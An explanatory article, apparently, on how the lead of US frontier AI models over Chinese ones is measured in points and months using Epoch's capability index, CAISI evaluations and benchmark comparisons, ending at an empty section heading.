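# Do leads in frontier AI widen or erode over time?

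## What is a lead in frontier AI, and how is it measured?

A lead in frontier AI is the gap between the most capable AI models at a given date, known as the frontier, and the best models of a rival company or country. Unless otherwise stated, the frontier includes only publicly released models, because outsiders can rarely test or date what a company keeps in-house. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the research group Epoch AI's capability index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Both companies are American, and their main foreign challengers are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. The United States and China are the main case because they build the best models, do most of the research and hold most of the computing power, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01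 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

The value of a lead depends heavily on whether it grows or shrinks. If better models bring in more money, more computing power or faster research, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up. If the lead shrinks instead, the leader has only some months to sell a capability nobody else offers, or to repair the software flaws that the capability exposes, before a rival has it too. A government therefore has reason to spend heavily on getting ahead if it expects leads to grow, but more reason to prepare for the capability becoming common if it expects them to shrink.

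The importance of a lead also depends on who can obtain the follower's model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps the parameters and lets others use the model only through its own service. When an open-weight model matches an older closed one, no single company controls that capability any longer, so the lead of closed models over open-weight ones is worth measuring separately.

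### Three measures of the same distance

A lead can be measured in three ways on a chart of capability over time, where the leader's and follower's curves both rise and the leader's is higher. The score gap is the vertical distance between the curves at one date, in points. The backward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's position today back to the leader's curve, which shows how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking lag is the horizontal distance from the leader's position today to the point where the follower's curve will reach the same height, which shows how much more time the follower needs.

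People who talk about "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag, as scaling01 points out. This makes sense because both of its endpoints are in the past, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the follower's future computing power and talent, and about how much AI will speed up the work. The two lags are equal if both curves are straight and parallel, but they differ once one curve bends.

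### Putting models on one scale

All three measures need a scale of capability. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, makes a poor scale because it can't separate models when the tasks are too hard or too easy for all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. The first GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the maximum, and most benchmarks become saturated within a few years or even months. Tracking a lead over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

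The usual tool for this is item response theory (IRT). It comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. If one student gets 60% on a hard exam and another gets 80% on an easy one, we can't tell from the raw marks who is better. But if other students sat both exams, the examiner can work out from their results how much harder the first one was and correct for it. When IRT is applied to AI, the models are treated as the students and the benchmark tasks as the exam questions.

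In its simplest form the theory rests on one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale as θ. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if capability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% if it is two units higher, and 12% if it is two units lower. Researchers can't observe θ or δ directly, so they use a computer to find the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures.

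CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses this one-parameter form when it evaluates Chinese models. Its May 2026 comparison used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five domains, from cybersecurity to mathematics. CAISI scales the scores so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In that comparison, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. The 250-point difference multiplies the odds by about four, so on a task that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 80% of the time.

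The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which supplies most of the long-run data on leads, works with the score on a whole benchmark instead of the result on each task. It also adds something that the simple formula lacks, a slope for each benchmark. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can differ a great deal in this respect. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A follower twenty percentage points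 behind on WeirdML is thus much further behind in capability than one that trails by the same margin on ARC-AGI. With the slopes in the formula, the index can allow for that.

The fit alone does not determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and all slopes are halved. Fixing two values sets the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, of August 2025, to 150. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than a model at 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI also warns that scores can shift slightly when new results enter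 the fit, even for models whose own results have not changed.

Some of the choices behind the index matter when a lead is small. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the group rescales multiple-choice tests before fitting so that random guessing earns zero, and it takes the best result when a model has run at several settings. In November 2026, Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, announced that the index had moved to a Bayesian method, which gives each score a range of plausible values. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. Soon afterwards, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to the handling of perfect scores, which the new method cannot use directly and replaces with 99.9%. The exact replacement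 matters because, on a logistic curve, the step from 99% to 99.9% is as large as the step from 50% to 91%.

This method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" but defend it as the simplest thing to try. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted numbers account for about 81% of the variation. But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while Google's did the reverse. A follower can therefore be level with the leader in one field and well behind in another, and its overall lag is an average over whatever the benchmarks happen to cover.

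### Why points and months can disagree

To convert points into months, one needs to know how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer). The frontier for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The exact rates depend on where one puts the break. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before and 15 after, so the pace roughly doubled in both analyses.

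The trend may have changed again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, against a previous high of 169. A straight line through the earlier reasoning models would have put the frontier at about 168 by then, with a 90% range for the next record that ends at about 174. The score is therefore at the very top of the range implied by the old trend. Bogaart and colleagues call it "just one data point", which seems right.

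A follower's backward-looking lag can stay constant while the score gap widens. With a lag of seven months, a follower is 3.5 points behind when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, and about 8 points behind once both speed up to 14 points a year. The lead has grown in points but not in months, and both measurements are correct. Conversely, a constant gap of 7 points is a lag of 14 months at the old pace and six months at the new one, so the lag can shrink while the score gap stays the same.

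A lead can also be measured in a third unit, the length of the tasks a model can complete. The evaluation group METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's fit as of October 2026, the time horizon of frontier models doubles about every 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the doubling time is four months, a seven-month lag means that the leader's time horizon is about 3.4 times the follower's. If the leader's horizon is four hours, the follower's is about 1.2 hours. Eight months later, their horizons are 16 and 4.8 hours. The lag and the ratio are unchanged, but the difference has grown from under three hours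 to more than eleven.

The doubling time is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* reports an older estimate of seven months, and at that pace the same lag would be only a factor of two. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double every 4.3 months. But METR has not measured several newer frontier models, including GPT-5.5, so the time horizon is of little use for measuring the latest leads.

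In these examples the follower kept pace. Suppose instead that the leader speeds up from 14 to 21 points a year while the follower, seven months behind, stays at 14. After one year the score gap has grown from 8 points to 15. At 14 points a year the follower would now need 13 months to reach the leader's current level, so the forward-looking lag has nearly doubled too. The backward-looking lag has risen only from seven months to a little under nine, because it depends on when the leader passed the follower's present level, and most of the leader's new progress came after that. If AI progress at the leading companies started to speed up further AI research, the backward-looking lag, which is the most commonly quoted measure, would be the slowest to show it.

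### Models arrive in steps

The curves on the chart are an idealisation. Companies release models every few weeks or months, and between releases the public frontier stands still. Epoch AI lists the models that set a new record on the index when they came out; these are the ones from August 2025 to March 2026:

| Record model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
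| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |

If a follower released a model on 1 March 2026 with a score of 152, there would be no exact date from which to count its lag, because no record model scored 152. Matching the follower to the next record above it, Gemini 3 Pro, gives a lag of 3.4 months, but this tends to understate the lag because Gemini 3 Pro was the better model. Matching it to the next record below, GPT-5 Pro, gives 4.8 months and tends to overstate the lag. Quoting both figures as a range is more honest than picking one, but a trivial difference in score can shift the range abruptly. For a follower at 150.2, the next record above is GPT-5 Pro, while for one at 150.4 it is Gemini 3 Pro, which makes the lag measured against that record six weeks shorter.

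The remaining method is to fit a straight line to the leader's records and another to the follower's, and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats the two sides alike and the slopes show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. However, the result depends on the kind of curve fitted, and a line smooths over any real break in the trend. The result can also differ from both matches. Epoch AI's fitted line for the frontier passed 152 in late September 2025, which would put the imaginary follower 5.2 months behind, longer than either match gives, because that autumn's records were somewhat below the line.

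Because progress comes in steps, the date of the comparison also matters. While a follower releases nothing, its backward-looking lag grows by a month every month, then drops on the day of its next release. A lag calculated on that day is therefore about the most favorable figure for the follower. The score gap, by contrast, jumps when the leader releases a model. On 1 March the imaginary follower was 4.2 points behind. Four days later, when GPT-5.4 Pro came out, it was 6.6 points behind, although its backward-looking lag had hardly changed. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the record on the index for about a year, longer than any model since. In a more extreme case, a follower that matched GPT-4 in mid-February 2024 would have been eleven months behind by the calendar but level in score.

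Release dates only approximate when a company first had a capability. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but according to scaling01, citing the company's documentation, its employees had been using a version of it since 24 February. If leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do, the true lead is larger than the gap between release dates.

### What counts as widening or erosion

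Months are the better unit for deciding whether a lead lasts, because a month is the same length on every benchmark and in every year, while an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. A lead widens if the backward-looking lag grows when measured the same way at successive dates. It is constant if the lag holds steady in months, even if a faster frontier makes the score gap larger. It erodes if the lag shrinks, and it is gone when the follower releases a model at least as capable as the leader's best. When the score gap moves differently from the lag, both matter. If two models compete directly, such as when one attacks a computer network and the other defends it, what matters is their capabilities that day, not the number of months between them.

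A single release can seldom show whether a lead is widening or eroding. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the record holder in April 2026, is 159 to 165. At 14 points a year, those six points equal about five months of progress. The errors in two models' scores partly cancel in a comparison, so the lag between them is somewhat more certain than that range suggests. Even so, a change of a month or two in the lag from one follower's release to the next is within the noise. Evidence of a trend has to come from a run of releases that move the lag in the same direction, preferably on more than one set of benchmarks. The forward-looking lag is worth checking separately whenever the leader's pace seems to have changed.

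## How far behind the United States have Chinese models been?

Two organisations have compared Chinese and American models on a single scale of overall capability for long enough to show whether the lag has changed. Epoch AI's index covers the years since 2023, and CAISI has evaluated successive Chinese models since September 2025. Neither has found a Chinese model in the lead. In Epoch AI's comparison, which runs to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

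### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, not just the days when a Chinese company released a model. It takes the best Chinese model available that day and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The average therefore includes the long waits between Chinese releases, so it should normally be longer than a lag measured on release day.

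The lag reached its maximum of 14 months in the spring of 2024. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. The figure makes China's position look worse than it was, because GPT-4 remained the best American model for most of that time.

The gap widened in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 145.3 in July, within 1.5 points of OpenAI's o3 from April. The next Chinese flagships did no better. Qwen3-Max also scored 145.3 in September, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. Over the same months the American record rose from 147.4, for xAI's Grok 4, to 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the gap grew from about 2 points to almost 9. At the end of the year no Chinese model had passed o3, so the lag was more than eight months.

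That last figure would have been about six months if Qwen3-Max had scored half a point higher, because the model would then have counted as level with o3. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max's score alone spans 13 points. Epoch AI's series is good evidence that Chinese models were behind throughout, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a lag of six months from one of eight.

### CAISI's evaluations

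CAISI began its series in September 2025 by testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark, and the difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI did not report a lag in months for the DeepSeek models or for Moonshot's November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged to be the best Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

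Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5, then three months old, on seven of eight benchmarks. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4, then five and a half months old, on two mathematics tests and one set of science questions, but lost on the other five. It was therefore more than three months behind, and roughly comparable with a strong American model from the previous spring.

The first estimate expressed in months came in May 2026, when CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The tests DeepSeek itself chose had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains: one in cybersecurity, two in software engineering, two in natural science, one in abstract reasoning and three in mathematics. It weighted the domains equally, so the only abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, counts as much as the three mathematics tests combined. CAISI committed to the benchmarks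 in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that evaluation, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On CAISI's scale 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten (the tripling for every 200 points is a rounded version of the same rule). The 460-point gap is therefore worth a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Each model's score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, GPT-5.5's odds of success are between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's.

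This factor applies to a single task of a given difficulty. The difference is smaller across a whole benchmark, which includes many tasks that both models solve easily or that neither can solve. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about four times V4 Pro's. On the three mathematics tests, the two models scored within three percentage points of each other.

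Two months later the lag seemed to have shrunk to six months. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. But CAISI had changed its set of tests in the meantime. It had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, so the comparison no longer covered abstract reasoning. It also added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

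On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity used to test both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored nearly the same, with overlapping error margins on every one. GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, with 41.7% against 43.8%. These results are hard to reconcile with GLM-5.2 being four months of American progress ahead of V4 Pro, the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Some of that gap may be real, since GLM-5.2 did better in cybersecurity, but the rest probably comes from the change of benchmarks. The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six is therefore weak evidence that the lag shrank.

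### Do the trend lines diverge?

In CAISI's chart for V4 Pro, the American trend line rises faster than the Chinese one. The news site The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, took this as a claim that the gap keeps widening. It countered that the gap has stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines different benchmarks. It also suspected CAISI of a political agenda.

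CAISI claims less in its text than in its chart. It puts the usual American lead at "roughly 8 months" and doesn't mention growth. If the lines do diverge, the lag must be growing in months as well as in points. If the American line rises by *a* points a month and the Chinese line by *b* points, the backward-looking lag grows by 1 − *b*/*a* months every month. For example, if Chinese models improve 80% as fast as American ones, the lag grows by 0.2 months a month, or 2.4 months a year. CAISI's series is too short to distinguish growth of that size from the ordinary variation between releases.

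The lines are also based on few models. CAISI fits each line by least squares to the models that set a record for their country, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. By May 2026 it had published evaluations of only five Chinese models, four of them from DeepSeek, so the Chinese line probably has about five points, few enough that one release can noticeably change its slope.

The American end has the same problem. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999, and GPT-5.5, released only about two and a half months later, scored 1260. That 261-point gap accounts for more than half of V4 Pro's 460-point deficit. Without GPT-5.5, the American line would be much flatter, but V4 Pro's lag in months would be the same because the American model it matches would still be GPT-5. CAISI draws a 95% band around each line to show the range of straight lines that fit the data, but it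 does not report a test of whether the two slopes differ.

The suspicion of bias has some basis. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and it published its first DeepSeek evaluation with a statement by the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". But its next estimate, for GLM-5.2, was more favorable to China. A better reason to doubt that the gap is widening is that the trend depends on the index used. In July 2026, scaling01 found that the US and Chinese lines converge on the Artificial Analysis index and would cross in late 2027. The same analyst found that they never cross on Epoch AI's index. The chart for V4 Pro is consistent with both a slowly growing lag and a constant one.

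### Kimi K3 and the race to match Mythos Preview

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, convinced many observers that the lag had collapsed. Fortune (2026) described it as a "Mythos-level" model, meaning one that matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, and said it had arrived months ahead of schedule. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

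The index gave a less dramatic result. From the first benchmark results, scaling01 calculated an unofficial ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. That score put it between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The fitted trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. The 4.4-to-5.3-month range is sensitive to small differences in score. In Epoch AI's list of record models, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2, slightly more than Kimi K3, which places Kimi K3 between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, or 5.3 to 7.1 months behind.

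The score was good, but it lay exactly on the trend line set by earlier Chinese models, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*. The impression of parity also depended on the date. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after new releases from four American companies, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

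scaling01 also made a forecast that one can check: when would a Chinese model reach the level of Mythos Preview? Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166. Extending the trend lines to 161 gave these dates:

| Trend line | Expected date | 90% interval | Months after April 2026 release |
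|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 |
| All Chinese record models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 |

The intervals are too narrow because the one for the national line treats the score of 161 as exact, and the other two seem to do the same. Moonshot's trend rises 13.8 points a year, so its date would be two and a half months earlier with a target of 158 and more than four months later with a target of 166. Fortune's reading that Kimi K3 had already caught up is right only if Mythos Preview's score is near the bottom of its range and Kimi K3's is near the top of its own.

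By early December 2026 the best candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced on 23 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview. It appears to have no published ECI score yet. If it stayed on Moonshot's trend, it would score about 159, two points short of 161. Other tests suggest it may have done better. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-6 Astra scores well above 161 on the ECI. But when scaling01 used that index to predict Kimi K3's ECI score, the result was almost three points higher than the score calculated from the benchmarks themselves.

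*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in cybersecurity alone, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026. So a Chinese model has probably reached Mythos Preview's level in that field, earlier than the forecast for overall capability. It is still unclear whether one has reached that level overall, and the two central dates in December have not yet passed. Z.ai may miss its date because it lacks a new model. GLM-5.5, which observers expected in November, may not appear until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

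### After the autumn releases

The American frontier moved quickly in the second half of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that July's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November. CAISI has not issued a new overall estimate to compare with these scores. It evaluated Kimi K3 only on cybersecurity and based that score on a single benchmark.

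The other estimates from the autumn disagree. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3% in October, a record low, but a percentage of a benchmark score can't be converted into months. EconoTimes reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model on a new measure, the Progress Index. The same article put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. That gap is hard to reconcile with Kimi passing GPT-6 Astra in October, because Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra only 5 points above GPT-6 Astra.

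The gap was wide on a harder test, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis built from 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. It is difficult enough that no model comes near the maximum score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported late-November scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best model from any other developer, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%, so every Chinese model on the list scored below that, and GPT-6.2 Astra had at least about twice their odds of success. The true difference may be larger, because the American models' safety filters block some of the tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. But a single benchmark from one month can't show a trend.

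The ECI scores allow a rough comparison over time. The last row assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed on Moonshot's trend. The scores come from different versions of the index, so differences of about a point between rows mean little.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.3 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 9 |
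| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 162 | 6.5 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 159 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 15 |

Measured in points, the American lead has grown since the middle of 2025, though not steadily. It shrank in the first half of 2026, when Chinese companies made up for a poor autumn, and the jump to 15 points comes largely from one model. If the American frontier had stayed on its earlier trend, it would have been at about 168 in November and the gap would have been 9 points, the same as a year before. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points since January 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

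The lag in months shows no clear trend. A score of 159 would place Kimi K3.1 Pro between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, six to seven and a half months behind on the day of its release. That is close to CAISI's estimates of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, and to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven. Some estimates are shorter. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models in 2026 at four months, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Since early 2025, Chinese models have most likely been six or seven months behind, and four to eight months is a reasonable range.

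The forward-looking lag may have grown. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, a Chinese company in July 2026 would have needed about six months to match the best American model at the time. In November, it would have needed about 13 months, or about eight if Claude Fable 5.2 turns out to be an outlier.

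## How much does the answer depend on the choice of benchmark?

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months, and two estimates for the same model can be half a year apart. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on its developer's benchmarks and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

This difference is more likely to come from the tests themselves than from a faulty installation. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That rules out the worst installation errors, although a multiple-choice test is a weak check on whether a model works properly during long tasks with software tools. The last column of this table divides GPT-5.5's odds of success by V4 Pro's.

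| Benchmark | Tasks public? | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 71% | 39 | 5.2 |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 78% | 34 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 79% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 81% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 96% | 6 | 2.7 |
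| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 5 | 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 99% | 3 | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 3 | infinite |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |

The gap was 7 points or less on six of the nine benchmarks and at least 33 points on the other three, none of which had appeared in DeepSeek's report. On the first six alone, V4 Pro would have looked nearly level with the best American model of the same month.

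### Public tests and held-out tests

Contamination, where a model sees the test questions during training, may inflate some benchmark scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that critics in 2025 said the American company Meta had tuned special variants of Llama 4 for a leaderboard and might have trained on test data, which Meta disputed. A held-out benchmark guards against contamination because its tasks are not public. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are both held-out, although a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

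CAISI's results are consistent with contamination but don't prove it. V4 Pro's largest deficit was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows the same pattern as V4 Pro in programming, scoring 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. Either both companies' models were trained on the public questions, or PortBench requires something that weaker models can't do. PortBench tasks require a model to rewrite a whole command-line program in another programming language, while SWE-Bench Verified tasks require it to fix one reported problem in existing code.

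Kimi K3 is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models do well only on public tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran K3 on AA-Briefcase, a private set of long office projects. K3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and scored 732 rating points above the previous model from its developer, Moonshot. Because the questions are private, K3 could not simply have memorised them, though a company can still gain an advantage by practising on similar tasks.

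Developers also gain by choosing which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 sorted the benchmarks by subject and found that 24 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts over many steps). None tested cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, and none was a serious mathematics test. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* states that the model's overall performance still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

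In June, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. On PortBench, CAISI measured scores of 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

Companies outside China also overstate their models' scores. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores, each with a developer's own result and an independent one for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% range of 3.5 to 6.6. The difference between American and Chinese developers was not statistically significant, though a sample of that size could miss a modest one. If both sides overstate equally, the errors roughly cancel when self-reported scores are compared with each other. Comparing a self-reported score with an independent one is riskier. Five extra points on SWE-Bench Verified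 would have lifted V4 Pro from 74% to 79%, the score that CAISI measured for Opus 4.6.

### How three points can equal thirty-four

The mathematics scores in the table look like a tie, but percentages shrink differences near the top of a scale. On SMT 2025, a set of high-school competition problems, V4 Pro got 96% and GPT-5.5 got 99%. The ratio of their odds of success is

(0.99/0.01) ÷ (0.96/0.04) = 99 ÷ 24 ≈ 4.1

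GPT-5.5 made a quarter as many mistakes. On PortBench the same calculation gives

(0.78/0.22) ÷ (0.44/0.56) ≈ 3.5 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 4.5

By this measure, a 3-point gap on the mathematics test is about as large as a 34-point gap on the programming test. A reader who simply subtracts percentages would see almost no gap in mathematics and a very large one in programming, even though the underlying gaps might be similar.

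The SMT 2025 comparison is uncertain because the test has only 58 questions, so three points are about two questions. Using CAISI's unrounded scores, 95.7% and 98.7%, instead of the rounded ones lowers the odds ratio from 4.1 to 3.4. If each score moves by CAISI's margin of error, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 10. The same calculation for PortBench gives 3.2 to 6.7. The other two mathematics tests don't help resolve this. The models tied on one, and on the other GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, which makes the odds ratio infinite even though the difference was less than one question out of 30.

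Small details of the set-up can outweigh the difference between models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, it used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how to format each answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Faulty questions have a similar effect. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. Stanford HAI describes a review that found invalid questions in all nine of the widely used benchmarks it examined.

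Item response theory quantifies this problem. In the one-parameter version that CAISI uses, the information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time, so eight or nine saturated questions provide about as much information as one well-matched question. The mathematics tests support neither the claim that V4 Pro had caught up in mathematics nor the claim that it was far behind.

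### Percentages of what?

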